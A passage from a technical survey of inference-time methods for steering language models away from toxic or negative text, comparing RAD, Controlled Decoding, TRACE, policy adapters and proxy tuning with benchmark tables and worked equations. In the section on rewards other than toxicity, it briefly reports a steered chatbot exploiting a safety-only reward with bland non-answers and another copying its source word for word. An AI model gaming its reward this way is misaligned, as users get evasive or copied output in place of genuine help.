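| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0% | 50% | 11.42 | 99% | 50% | 11.42 |
| PPO | 43.13% | 94% | 15.16 | 32% | 4% | 15.54 |
| Quark | 46.55% | 95% | 14.54 | 28% | 3% | 14.72 |
| RAD | 43.94% | 95% | 16.70 | 50% | 8% | 17.79 |

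When steering towards positive text, RAD performs about as well as PPO, slightly worse than Quark, and better than DExperts, which reached 36% on negative prompts. Troshin and colleagues repeated the test with RAD and got almost the same result as the original, 43.87%. RAD continued the prompt "Meanwhile the iron and lead", for instance, with "industries, which provide a great deal of economic and social support".

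The classifier that scores these texts is not independent of the methods being compared. PPO and Quark used it as their reward. RAD did not, but Deng and Raffel finished training its reward model on SST-2, which was also used to train the classifier.

RAD at this setting is clearly weaker at steering towards negative text. It left 50% of the continuations of positive prompts positive, compared with 36% for DExperts and 28% for Quark. Deng and Raffel's claim to beat all other weighted decoding methods covers only negative and neutral prompts. Doubling β to 60 lowers the share of positive continuations only to 45%. The obstacle seems to be the short list of candidates. After a positive prompt, few of the 20 most probable tokens lead to negative text, and RAD cannot select a token outside that list, whatever the value of β. With 50 candidates and β = 30, the share falls to 36%, the same as for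 DExperts, but perplexity rises to 26.49.

### Steering LLaMA with the same reward model

Deng and Raffel next used the toxicity model, unchanged, to steer Meta's 2023 LLaMA models, the largest of which has more than 500 times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small. The results are again for k = 20 and β = 50.

| Base model | Average maximum toxicity, unsteered | With RAD | Toxicity probability, unsteered | With RAD | Perplexity, unsteered | With RAD |
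|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.338 | 0.250 | 0.212 | 0.097 | 12.93 | 14.21 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.336 | 0.253 | 0.204 | 0.103 | 11.81 | 13.00 |
| LLaMA 33B | 0.337 | 0.258 | 0.210 | 0.109 | 10.80 | 11.96 |
| LLaMA 65B | 0.337 | 0.260 | 0.215 | 0.108 | 10.42 | 11.56 |

On LLaMA, RAD roughly halves the number of prompts that lead to toxic text, and it works almost as well on the largest model as on the smallest. But the effect is much weaker than on GPT-2 Large, where the same β cut average maximum toxicity by 52%, compared with 23% to 26% on LLaMA. Deng and Raffel had to raise β to 200 to bring LLaMA 7B's average maximum toxicity down to 0.185, about the level of steered GPT-2. The loss of fluency is probably also larger than the table shows, because they generated the unsteered text with nucleus sampling and the steered text from the top 20 tokens.

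Their explanation is that the two models split text into different tokens. GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Large share a tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, but LLaMA has its own. Suppose LLaMA splits "disgusting" into "dis", "gust" and "ing", while GPT-2 has a single token for the whole word. When LLaMA proposes "dis", the reward model has to score a text ending in a fragment it has rarely processed in that position, because the word was always a single token in its training data. The score may then be badly off, and by the time the word is complete, RAD has already chosen its first two pieces.

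IBM's code turns each candidate back into text and splits it again with the reward model's tokeniser. This lets any reward model score any base model's output, but the text can still end mid-word. *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (2025), which steers models that process both images and text, converts in the other direction. It turns the reward model's top tokens into text and finds the matching token or tokens in the base model's vocabulary.

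Deng and Raffel did not test their tokeniser explanation, but they recommended taking the reward model from the same family as the base model. Troshin and colleagues later did so, steering Llama 2 7B with a reward model built on TinyLlama, which has the same tokeniser. At β = 50, average maximum toxicity was 0.162 and toxicity probability was 0.010, slightly better than RAD's results on GPT-2 Large. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because TinyLlama is also about nine times the size of GPT-2 Small and the base model was newer. The result does show that RAD can steer a much larger base model than GPT-2 Large just as strongly.

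### Scoring all the candidates at once

The main drawback of RAD's design is that the reward model has to process every candidate separately. GeDi and DExperts avoid this because their small models return a number for every token in the vocabulary at once. Troshin and colleagues gave RAD's reward model the same ability. In their variant, the score of a candidate token v after the text x is

score(v | x) = h(x) · w + h(x) · W e(v)

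where h(x) is the vector that the reward model computes from the text so far, e(v) is a fixed vector for the token, and the vector w and matrix W are learned. The first term scores the text as it stands, and the second estimates how much the new token would change that score.

For toxicity, this simpler model performs almost as well as RAD. When Troshin and colleagues trained it on the same comments, it reached an average maximum toxicity of 0.185 at k = 20 and β = 50, against 0.184 for RAD, with a perplexity of 12.26 against 12.09. For sentiment, they got the best results by training it to imitate the scores of RAD's own reward model. It then made 35% of the continuations of negative prompts positive at a perplexity of 14.1, while RAD reached the same share at a perplexity of 14.9.

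Separate scoring could still matter for rules that depend on exact combinations of words. Troshin and colleagues give the example of a list of allowed and blocked people, where neither the first name nor the surname alone determines whether someone is blocked. They built an artificial dataset with 1,024 first names and 1,024 surnames. RAD's reward model learned it almost perfectly, but the simpler model could not, because its vectors have too few dimensions to store that many independent combinations.

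Later methods have kept RAD's step of adding a learned reward to the logits of the top k tokens. *SyRuP* (2026) uses this step to make a model follow its system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. *SyRuP* also adds a second term to each logit, which measures how much the system prompt changes the base model's logits compared with a neutral prompt. Each term has its own control strength, so a developer can turn off either one.

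## Controlled Decoding, which predicts the reward of the finished text

An unfinished text can seem to deserve a low reward even when the finished text would earn a high one. For example, a review that begins "I hated the first half" sounds negative, but it may continue with "but" and then praise. To choose between candidate tokens, a controller therefore needs to predict the reward of the texts the base model would write after each one. Controlled Decoding and related methods learn to predict this from the base model's own continuations, whereas Reward-Augmented Decoding learns from comments and reviews written by people.

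### The ideal correction to each token

The KL-penalised objective described earlier has an exact solution. With τ in place of 1/β, as Cohen and colleagues write it, the best steered distribution is

p*(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/τ) / Z

where Z is the sum of p(y) · exp(r(y)/τ) over all texts. To see why, solve this formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = τ log(p*(y)/p(y)) + τ log Z, and substitute the result into the objective:

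E[r(y)] − τ · KL(q ‖ p) = τ log Z − τ · KL(q ‖ p*)

The first term on the right does not depend on q. The KL divergence in the second term is zero when q equals p* and positive otherwise, so p* is the unique optimum.

In the earlier example, the base model writes positive text 20% of the time, and only positive text gets a reward of 1. With τ = 0.5, the formula gives negative text a weight of 0.8 · e⁰ = 0.8 and positive text a weight of 0.2 · e² = 1.48. Dividing each weight by their sum, 2.28, gives steered probabilities of 0.35 for negative text and 0.65 for positive text. The objective is then 0.41, compared with 0.20 without steering. Always writing positive text also gives about 0.20, because the penalty of 0.80 cancels most of the reward.

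A language model has to sample from p* one token at a time. The probability of a token under p* comes from adding up all the texts that begin with the text so far and that token:

p*(x_t | x_<t) ∝ p(x_t | x_<t) · E[exp(r(y)/τ) | x_≤t]

E averages over the base model's own continuations of x_≤t, so the ideal correction to a token's logit is the logarithm of the expected exponentiated reward. Cohen and colleagues prove that sampling tokens this way is equivalent to sampling whole texts from p*.

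In the film review, suppose the base model gives "because" a probability of 0.6 and "but" a probability of 0.4. The review ends positively 10% of the time after "because" and 90% of the time after "but". If a positive review earns a reward of 1 and τ is again 0.5, the averages are 0.9 + 0.1e² = 1.64 for "because" and 0.1 + 0.9e² = 6.75 for "but". Multiplying these averages by the base probabilities and rescaling raises the probability of "but" from 0.40 to 0.73.

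### The correction that Controlled Decoding uses

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, use a simpler correction. They define the value V(x_≤t) of an unfinished text as the average reward of the finished text when the base model continues it without any steering. At each step, they maximise the expected value after the next token, minus a KL penalty for that token alone. The solution is

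steered probability ∝ p(x_t | x_<t) · exp(β · V(x_≤t))

This has the same form as Reward-Augmented Decoding. Mudgal and colleagues prove that it is the best solution to their token-by-token objective, which they acknowledge is more restrictive than the objective for whole texts.

The simpler correction is close to the ideal one when control is weak. At β = 2, it gives "but" a probability of 0.77, compared with 0.73 for the ideal correction. At β = 10, it gives 0.9995, compared with 0.86. As in Reward-Augmented Decoding, the average reward doesn't account for later steering, so at high β Controlled Decoding rules out openings that it could still have steered to a high-reward text.

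### Training the prefix scorer

The controller is a prefix scorer, a model that predicts V from an unfinished text. Mudgal and colleagues train it in two ways.

CD-FUDGE takes its name from Yang and Klein's method. The base model writes replies to a set of prompts, and a reward model scores each finished reply. The prefix scorer then learns to predict that reward r from every prefix of the reply, by minimising

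loss = ½ Σ (V(x_≤t) − r)²

As in Reward-Augmented Decoding, the best prediction for a shared prefix is an average, here the average reward that defines V.

The value of a partial text is the average of its possible values one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities. In the film review, the value before the next word is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.42. CD-Q trains the prefix scorer so that its predictions follow this rule, and uses the actual reward only at the end of the reply. Over many updates, the final rewards come to influence the predictions at earlier tokens.

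CD-Q can be trained on text that doesn't come from the base model. Its targets are also less noisy, because each one averages over all possible next tokens instead of depending on a single ending. When Mudgal and colleagues used both scorers to predict the length of finished replies, CD-FUDGE's predictions were much noisier. But training CD-Q requires the base model's full next-token distribution, whereas training CD-FUDGE requires only sampled text.

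### Choosing among short continuations

The prefix scorer can also steer without changing any token's probability. In the blockwise version of Controlled Decoding, the base model writes K alternative continuations of M tokens each. The program keeps the one with the highest predicted value and repeats this from there until the reply is complete. This requires no logits during generation, so it could work through any API that continues a partly written text. It resembles best-of-K sampling, which chooses among K complete replies, but users can start reading after the first block.

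Mudgal and colleagues tested their methods on PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model. They built the prefix scorer from the same model, so the controller was as large as the base model. Their three goals were longer replies, more helpful and harmless replies, and better summaries. They did not use the standard toxicity and sentiment benchmarks.

When the reward was length, blockwise CD-Q with six candidates per block did about as well as best-of-50 at a similar KL divergence, partly because the effects of repeated choices add up. Choosing the best of K samples shifts the distribution by a KL divergence of at most log K − (K−1)/K, which is 0.96 for K = 6 and 2.93 for K = 50. Three rounds of choosing among six can therefore shift it about as far as one choice among 50.

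The helpfulness and harmlessness test is closer to detoxification. A larger PaLM 2 model compared steered replies with unsteered ones. Token-by-token control did only slightly better than methods that train the base model. Both blockwise versions improved the replies substantially, but neither matched best-of-K. Blockwise CD-Q also did worse than best-of-K on summaries.

Inaccurate predictions are a likely cause. Given two replies that people had ranked, CD-Q's prefix scorer picked the preferred one 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model it learned from and 50% for guessing. Blocks shorter than the maximum of 32 tokens generally gave worse results.

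The prefix scorer transferred well to other models. Mudgal and colleagues attached it unchanged to PaLM 2-S for the length task and to PaLM 2-XS for helpfulness and harmlessness, and it performed about as well as best-of-K in both cases. They also combined two rewards without retraining. Steering for helpfulness and harmlessness alone made replies longer. Subtracting a length reward kept the length stable, but the replies then won less often against the base model's.

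### CriticControl, tested on sentiment and toxicity

CriticControl, an earlier method from *Critic-Guided Decoding for Controlled Text Generation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2022), did use the two benchmark tasks, or close variants of them. In actor-critic reinforcement learning, one model (the actor) chooses actions, and another (the critic) predicts the resulting reward so that the actor can improve. CriticControl freezes the actor, GPT-2, trains only the critic, and then uses the critic to steer GPT-2.

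During training, GPT-2 completes prompts, and a reward model estimates the probability that each finished text has the desired attribute. The critic learns to predict this probability at every token, partly by matching its own predictions at later tokens, as in CD-Q. Kim and colleagues sampled the completions at a temperature above 1 so that the critic would learn from more varied text. The critic therefore learns to predict rewards for completions from a more random version of GPT-2 than the one it later steers.

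When generating, CriticControl multiplies the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens by

V(x_≤t) / V(x_<t)

In the film review, V is 0.42 before the next word. CriticControl multiplies the probability of "but" by 0.9/0.42 = 2.14 and that of "because" by 0.1/0.42 = 0.24, which gives "but" a probability of 0.86. This is the version of Bayes' rule that FUDGE uses, except that FUDGE drops the denominator V and rescales the results, whereas CriticControl keeps V so that the ten adjusted tokens stay on the same scale as the rest of the vocabulary. The ideal correction at β = 10 also gave 0.86, because when rewards are either 0 or 1, it approaches Bayes' rule as β increases.

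For sentiment, Kim and colleagues gave the model the first eight tokens of film reviews and steered it towards positive text. The base model was GPT-2 Medium, fine-tuned on film reviews.

| Method | Positive rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, unsteered | 57% | 11.91 |
| PPLM | 60% | 142.11 |
| GeDi | 84% | 38.94 |
| CriticControl | 90% | 12.97 |
| PPO | 94% | 13.43 |
| PPO with CriticControl | 99% | 13.44 |

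CriticControl comes close to PPO, which trains the base model itself, and improves the PPO-trained model further. But the unsteered model already wrote positive text more than half the time, so this task is much easier than getting positive text from the standard negative prompts. The classifier that judged the results was also the same type as the one that supplied the reward, and both were fine-tuned on the same film reviews.

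Human raters saw a much smaller improvement. In 200 comparisons with the unsteered model, they found CriticControl's text more positive 41% of the time and less positive 36%. Compared with GeDi's text, they were evenly split on positivity but preferred CriticControl's fluency by 42% to 32%.

For detoxification, Kim and colleagues steered GPT-2 Large on the standard 10,000 non-toxic prompts. They report a toxicity probability of 0.081, compared with 0.520 without steering and 0.128 for DExperts. The comparison is uncertain because they describe evaluating 10,000 generated sentences in total, which would be one continuation per prompt, while the earlier figures are based on 25. However, their raters found CriticControl's text less toxic than that of GPT-2 or DExperts.

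### Rectification, which limits risky tokens

In *Systematic Rectification of Language Models via Dead-end Analysis* (2023), Cao and colleagues predict only the risk of a toxic ending and use it to cap each token's probability. The method is based on dead ends, which a later paper, *Successor Features for Efficient Multisubject Controlled Text Generation* (2023), defines as points in the text from which an undesired ending will follow with at least a given probability. For example, if a token leads to a point where a toxic ending is at least 70% likely, the controller should choose that token no more than 30% of the time.

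To learn the risk, Cao and colleagues give a reward of −1 to a text that ends up toxic and 0 to any other. The value Q of choosing a token then lies between −1 and 0, and the rule becomes

steered probability of a token ≤ 1 + Q

In theory, Q should measure the risk that remains even if every later token is chosen as safely as possible. The training data contain too few alternatives at each step to estimate this, so the controller instead learns how often ordinary continuations turn toxic. This can make the limit stricter than necessary.

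The limit has no effect on a token whose probability is already below it. For example, a token with a probability of 0.2 and a 60% risk has a limit of 0.4, so its probability stays the same. Cao and colleagues therefore add a threshold ε and use the limit (1 + Q − ε) / (1 − ε). With ε = 0.3, the same token's limit falls to 0.14. The method also removes any token with a risk of 70% or more at this setting.

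The controller is built on GPT-2 Small. To train it, Cao and colleagues took the openings of online comments, had the base model write ten continuations of each, and kept only the most and least toxic of the ten. This selection gives the controller clear examples of both outcomes, but it also means the risk it learns is not the base model's true rate of toxicity.

With ε = 0.4, GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries for 6% of non-toxic prompts, down from 32%, and for 18.5% of toxic prompts, down from 83%. GeDi had hardly any effect on toxic prompts in the test by Krause and colleagues, although they used a different model and only ten continuations per prompt.

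The same controller worked on GPT-3 through an API that returned the top 100 log-probabilities. On especially difficult prompts, it reduced GPT-3's toxicity rate from 54% to 5% at ε = 0.3. At the same ε, GPT-2 XL's toxicity rate fell from 61% to 10%, while its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 17.5 to 21.6.

Cao and colleagues also tested late steering. One prompt describes a taxi driver who drives away yelling. When steered from the start, GPT-2 XL continued with a harmless sentence that Perspective scored at 0.03. When steering began only after the model had written "I'm going to kill", the controller could avoid naming a person as the victim, but the text still scored 0.44.

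### TRACE, which averages over every continuation

Value functions learn from a limited sample of continuations, which makes rare outcomes hard to predict. *TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) instead uses a much simpler model in place of the base model when looking ahead, so that it can average over every continuation exactly.

The simpler model is a hidden Markov model. It treats text as the output of a system that moves between hidden states, often several thousand. Each state has its own probabilities for which token appears and which state comes next. Given the current state, earlier tokens don't affect what follows. Weng and colleagues train this model once, on millions of texts sampled from the base model, and can then reuse it for any goal.

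For each goal, they also fit a very simple classifier. It gives every token v in the vocabulary a weight w(v) between 0 and 1 and estimates the probability that a text is non-toxic by multiplying the weights of all its tokens. Fitting the weights takes about ten seconds.

Because both parts are so simple, the average over all futures takes only a short calculation. Let F(z, n) be the expected product of the weights of the next n tokens when the current state is z. With no tokens left, F is 1. Otherwise,

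F(z, n) = Σ P(z′ | z) · w̄(z′) · F(z′, n − 1), where the sum runs over all next states z′

Here w̄(z′) is the average weight of the tokens that state z′ produces. TRACE calculates these values before generation starts, working backwards from the end of the text.

Suppose the text can be in two states, "calm" and "angry", with average weights of 1 and 0.5, and has a 90% chance of staying in its current state at each token. With one token left, F is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 for "calm" and 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 for "angry". With two tokens left, we also multiply each state's weight by its one-token F, which gives 0.88 for "calm" and 0.34 for "angry".

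Suppose two candidate tokens are harmless in themselves, each with a weight of 1. The hidden Markov model is 80% likely to be in the calm state after the first token and 20% likely after the second. With two more tokens to come, the first token's score is 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.34 = 0.77 and the second's is 0.2 × 0.88 + 0.8 × 0.34 = 0.45. TRACE multiplies the base model's probabilities by these scores and rescales, which raises the first token's probability relative to the second's before anything offensive has appeared.

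If the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is non-toxic, and τ = 1, these scores are exactly the averages the ideal correction requires. But they are exact only for the hidden Markov model and the simple classifier. Multiplying separate weights ignores word order, so an insult counts the same even when the sentence denies it. Weng and colleagues confirm that neural classifiers predict toxicity clearly better than the simple one.

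### Using the base model's view of the context

A hidden Markov model also retains little information about earlier words. *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "they fired the coach after just one". Replacing "coach" with "employee" should make "season" a less likely next word, but the hidden Markov model's predictions barely change.

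Learning to Look Ahead (LTLA) uses the base model to process the context and the hidden Markov model only to predict future text. A small added layer estimates which state the hidden Markov model should be in from the base model's last hidden state, the vector that summarises the text so far. The rest works as in TRACE. LTLA reduced the perplexity of the hidden Markov model's predictions by 10–15% overall and by 60% for the next token.

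The improvement requires more access to the base model. TRACE needs only sampled text and next-token probabilities, but LTLA also needs hidden states, which text-generation APIs do not normally return.

Both papers report results for GPT-2 Large on the standard non-toxic prompts. TRACE's stronger setting exaggerates the differences between the candidates' scores during generation. DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains the base model itself on pairs of better and worse texts.

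| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.385 | 0.254 | 25.57 | 0.87 |
| DPO | 0.180 | 0.026 | 21.59 | 0.76 |
| TRACE | 0.187 | 0.026 | 27.51 | 0.87 |
| TRACE, stronger setting | 0.163 | 0.016 | 29.83 | 0.85 |
| LTLA | 0.152 | 0.015 | 29.81 | 0.85 |

TRACE removes about as much toxicity as DPO, keeps more of the base model's variety, and slows generation by only about 10%. It is not clearly better than earlier controllers. In Deng and Raffel's 2023 rescoring, where the unsteered model scored almost the same as in Weng and colleagues' comparison, Reward-Augmented Decoding had an average maximum toxicity of 0.183 and a toxicity probability of 0.014. Weng and colleagues leave out Reward-Augmented Decoding and list DExperts with its much higher 2021 scores.

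TRACE also worked on the newer Gemma 2B. On 1,000 prompts, it reduced toxicity probability from 0.23 to 0.02 and raised perplexity from 15.75 to 17.68. Training the hidden Markov model on one million samples instead of ten million gave a toxicity probability of 0.03.

LTLA's toxicity probability is 0.015, only slightly below TRACE's 0.016, a difference of about ten prompts out of 10,000. The word-by-word classifier may now be the main limitation, since better predictions of the future text help little if the controller cannot judge them accurately. Yidou-Weng and colleagues describe their result as a reduction in "average toxicity" from 0.254 to 0.015, but these figures are toxicity probabilities.

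LTLA can also steer models that process images, whereas an ordinary hidden Markov model cannot take images into account. Yidou-Weng and colleagues had the two-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL caption hateful memes. Average maximum toxicity was 0.249 without steering, 0.224 when the prompt asked for inoffensive language, and 0.188 with LTLA, though perplexity rose from 2.36 to 3.56.

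## Policy adapters, small models trained by reinforcement learning

The controllers in the last three sections learn from text that people wrote or that the base model produced without steering. None of them learns from the steered text itself. Lu and colleagues train their controller on exactly that. In Inference-time Policy Adapters (IPA), a small language model called the adapter writes text jointly with the frozen base model, a reward function scores the result, and reinforcement learning changes the adapter's weights to raise the score. ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for whatever chooses the next action, here the next token.)

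### Multiplying two distributions

At each step, the base model and the adapter read the same text, and each assigns a probability to every token in their shared vocabulary. IPA multiplies the two probabilities of each token v and divides by Z, the sum of all the products:

steered P(v) = P_base(v) · P_adapter(v) / Z

Suppose the text so far is "My new boss is a" and there are only three possible tokens. The probabilities are made up.

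| Next token | Base model | Adapter | Product | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| moron | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| lawyer | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| genius | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.11 |

The products add up to 0.27, and dividing each by this sum gives the last column. "Lawyer" overtakes "moron" because the adapter makes it six times as likely. "Genius" hardly gains, because the base model gives it a low probability and "lawyer" gains most of the probability that "moron" loses.

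An adapter that starts as an ordinary language model changes the output even before reinforcement learning, because its probabilities are multiplied by the base model's. It would have no effect only if it gave every token the same probability. If the adapter were an exact copy of the base model, multiplying would square each probability, and probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 after rescaling, the same as sampling from the base model at a temperature of 0.5. DExperts avoids this by subtracting the logits of a second small model, which cancels whatever the two small models have in common. IPA has no second small model, so training has to correct for the adapter's general tendencies.

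In principle, the product can express any correction, including the ideal one from the previous section. In the film review, that correction multiplied "because" by 1.64 and "but" by 6.75. An adapter that gives the two words probabilities of 0.20 and 0.80 has the same effect, since only the ratio between the two numbers matters. It raises the probability of "but" from 0.40 to 0.73.

Kim, Chang and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Universal Reasoner* for UniR, a later method that uses the same product. If training reaches the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, the small model's log-probabilities match the ideal corrections. They could not check the match directly, but on school mathematics problems their small model gave correct answers a higher total log-probability than wrong ones, and training widened the gap. However, they trained without the KL penalty, so the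 proof applies to a somewhat different objective from the one they used.

### Training the adapter

For detoxification, Lu and colleagues start with an ordinary GPT-2 Large as the adapter. The program samples continuations from the steered distribution, Perspective scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the adapter. Perspective also scores the outputs in the final test. The training cycle runs for 18,000 steps, with a small KL penalty to preserve fluency. Each update requires the base model's probabilities but not its gradients.

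IPA's rewards are computed on text from the steered system, so they already reflect the steering of later tokens. The value function in Controlled Decoding instead estimates the reward if the unsteered base model writes the rest of the text. However, IPA has no separate setting for control strength, so users can't adjust how strongly the adapter intervenes after training.

The main algorithm is Quark, which sorts generated texts into bands by reward and trains the model to write text belonging to a requested band. At generation time, the program requests the best band. Lu and colleagues also tried PPO and NLPO, a variant of PPO that restricts the model to its more probable tokens during training. All three worked about equally well on GPT-2 Large:

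| Algorithm | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quark | 0.138 | 0.031 | 11.94 |
| PPO | 0.125 | 0.029 | 12.47 |
| NLPO | 0.136 | 0.032 | 12.13 |

### A stand-in for the base model

Running GPT-3 for every token of every training text would be too expensive, so IPA replaces it during training with an **approximate policy**, a smaller model that behaves similarly. After training, the adapter steers GPT-3 itself.

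The stand-in can be an unmodified smaller model from the same family as the base model. This works if the smaller model handles the task in roughly the same way, as GPT-2 does when it continues a web page. Otherwise, Lu and colleagues distil the base model by fine-tuning GPT-2 XL to reproduce GPT-3's responses to a set of prompts. They needed distillation for a task that involved writing a sentence with given keywords in a given order, because plain GPT-2 cannot follow such an instruction.

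For that task, GPT-3's responses cost $28.59, compared with $156.82 for fine-tuning GPT-3 through OpenAI. The $28.59 excludes local computing. Training for all the experiments took about 3,000 GPU hours.

GPT-3 might continue a text differently from the stand-in model used to train the adapter. GeDi and Reward-Augmented Decoding have a similar drawback.

### Results on toxicity

The next table covers the standard non-toxic prompts, with 25 continuations each. "GPT-3" is text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions. This is probably why it starts out much less toxic than GPT-2.

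| Base model and method | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.527 | 0.520 | 11.31 |
| GPT-2 Large, IPA | 0.138 | 0.031 | 11.94 |
| GPT-3, unsteered | 0.275 | 0.197 | 10.65 |
| GPT-3, ten examples in the prompt | 0.208 | 0.145 | 17.83 |
| GPT-3, fine-tuned on non-toxic text | 0.254 | 0.176 | 20.19 |
| GPT-3, DExperts | 0.223 | 0.112 | 23.41 |
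| GPT-3, IPA trained on GPT-2 | 0.150 | 0.056 | 10.34 |
| GPT-3, IPA trained on distilled GPT-3 | 0.101 | 0.028 | 12.68 |

The adapter trained on GPT-2 cuts GPT-3's average maximum toxicity by 45%, and the one trained on the distilled stand-in cuts it by 63%. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation falls from about one in five to one in 18 with the first adapter and one in 36 with the second. Both adapters reduce toxicity clearly more than fine-tuning GPT-3 on non-toxic text, which uses no reward.

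The distilled stand-in produces less toxic but also less fluent text, so part of its advantage may come from stronger steering. It is also a larger model, GPT-2 XL instead of GPT-2 Large.

The slight drop in perplexity from 10.65 to 10.34 is weak evidence that steering made GPT-3 more fluent, because perplexity was measured with GPT-2 XL and the adapter is GPT-2 Large. Multiplying GPT-3's probabilities by the adapter's favours text to which another GPT-2 model will assign high probability.

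On GPT-2 Large, IPA scored 0.138, compared with 0.196 for Quark, which trains GPT-2 Large itself. Quark's score dates from 2022, so IPA's large apparent lead is as doubtful as that of Reward-Augmented Decoding. The GPT-3 rows are less affected because none of them comes from the 2022 comparison.

The adapter can be very small. Lu and colleagues tested adapters of five sizes on GPT-3, all trained with GPT-2 in place of GPT-3. The smallest, a distilled GPT-2 that they describe as a thousandth of GPT-3's size, reduced toxicity about as well as the GPT-2 Large adapter.

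Human raters compared pairs of continuations for 100 prompts. They saw no difference in toxicity between most pairs:

| Comparison with unsteered GPT-3 | IPA less toxic | GPT-3 less toxic | IPA more fluent | GPT-3 more fluent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPA trained on GPT-2 | 17% | 9% | 27% | 23% |
| IPA trained on distilled GPT-3 | 18% | 5% | 26% | 21% |

With so few prompts, chance could easily produce a result of 17 against 9, but 18 against 5 is harder to attribute to chance. The raters found the steered text about as relevant to the prompt as the original. They also preferred both adapters to DExperts on toxicity, by 15% to 9% and 14% to 6%. The adapter trained on GPT-2 was practically even with the fine-tuned GPT-3, at 13% to 12%.

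### Rewards other than toxicity

Reinforcement learning can use any reward that a program can calculate, even without labelled examples. In the keyword task, the reward was the product of a fluency score and a check that all the keywords appeared in order. GPT-3 met the requirement in 37% of its sentences, GPT-4 in 85%, and GPT-3 with an adapter in 89%.

The reward needs careful design, because the adapter will exploit whatever the reward leaves out. When Lu and colleagues steered a chatbot with a safety score alone, it began giving bland answers such as "I don't know" or "I'm not sure". Multiplying the safety score by scores for coherence and engagement fixed this, but safety fell from 0.85 to 0.78. In another experiment, they rewarded a chatbot only for staying faithful to a source text, and it often copied the source word for word.

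### What the adapter needs from an API

Lu and colleagues present IPA as a way to steer models that outsiders cannot fine-tune, such as GPT-4. They acknowledge as a limitation, however, that IPA cannot steer GPT-4 either, because OpenAI gave users the model's text but not its logits.

With a distilled stand-in for the base model, training IPA requires only samples of the base model's text. Generation requires more access. IPA needs an API that returns token probabilities at every step and can continue a partly written reply, as DExperts did to steer GPT-3. IPA is therefore a black-box method in the sense that it uses no weights, gradients or activations, but it does not work with text alone. If a provider withdraws log-probabilities, even an already trained adapter becomes unusable.

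The need for a shared vocabulary is another restriction. In UniR's experiments, a small Qwen model, trained together with a three-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve mathematics problems, raised the average score of a frozen 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from 51.1 to 53.6. But when Kim and colleagues attached a Llama module to a Qwen model, using a method that matches tokens between the two vocabularies, the average fell from 35.6 without steering to 18.3.

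UniR also includes a control that the toxicity experiments lack. Multiplying the three-billion-parameter model's probabilities by those of an untrained small model raised the average score only from 33.7 to 35.2. Training the small model with reinforcement learning raised the combined score to 42.7, compared with the 40.3 that Kim and colleagues got by training all of the larger model's weights. Most of the improvement therefore comes from training on the reward, not from combining two models.

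### Proxy tuning, which trains the small model alone

Proxy tuning (Liu et al., 2024) does not train the large model. It uses the DExperts formula with α = 1, where the expert is a small model after tuning and the anti-expert is the same model before tuning. Developers often publish both versions, and then the user doesn't need to train anything.

Rearranging the formula for the ideal steered distribution showed that a text's reward equals τ log(p*/p) plus a constant. If a small model is perfectly tuned by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the ratio of its new probabilities to its old ones therefore contains the reward. Proxy tuning applies that reward to the large model through the difference between the small model's tuned and untuned logits. The transfer is exact for whole texts, but for single tokens it assumes that the large model would continue the text as the small one does.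 IPA's stand-in relies on the same assumption.

Proxy tuning was not tested on either of the two benchmark tasks in these experiments. It was tested for toxicity on ToxiGen, the test with hateful statements mentioned earlier, where it reduced the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2's toxic output from 70.4% to 0.1%. Averaged over five measures, including toxicity, mathematics and truthfulness, proxy tuning closed 91% of the gap between that model and Meta's chat version.

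The large model does not always contribute much. With a 7-billion-parameter coding model as the expert, the steered 13-billion-parameter model solved 65.7% of a set of programming problems, while the expert alone solved 68.9%.

In their GPT-3.5 experiment, Liu and colleagues could steer only the first token of an answer because the API could not continue a partial reply. They therefore used multiple-choice questions, where accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%.

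### Bringing the large model back into training

*CPT* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) points out a mismatch in proxy tuning. The small model is trained to answer correctly by itself, but at generation time its logits are only one part of a sum. Consistent Proxy Tuning computes the training loss from the whole sum while changing only the small model's weights. This resembles IPA, but CPT learns from correct answers instead of a reward.

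When the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model steered the 13-billion-parameter one, average accuracy on six classification and question-answering datasets was 72.99%, compared with 70.58% for ordinary proxy tuning. The tuned small model reached 70.62% alone, so adding the large model through ordinary proxy tuning had not improved accuracy. The improved method requires a query to the large model for every training example.

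Xie, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls*, reduce that cost with a new kind of stand-in, a Gaussian process. This statistical model predicts a value for a new input from the known values of similar inputs and estimates the prediction's uncertainty. As a simplified example, suppose it has been fitted to one input, for which the large model's logit was 2. For a new input with a similarity of 0.8, it predicts 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, with a variance of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. For an input with a similarity of 0.1, it predicts 0.2, with a variance of 0.99.

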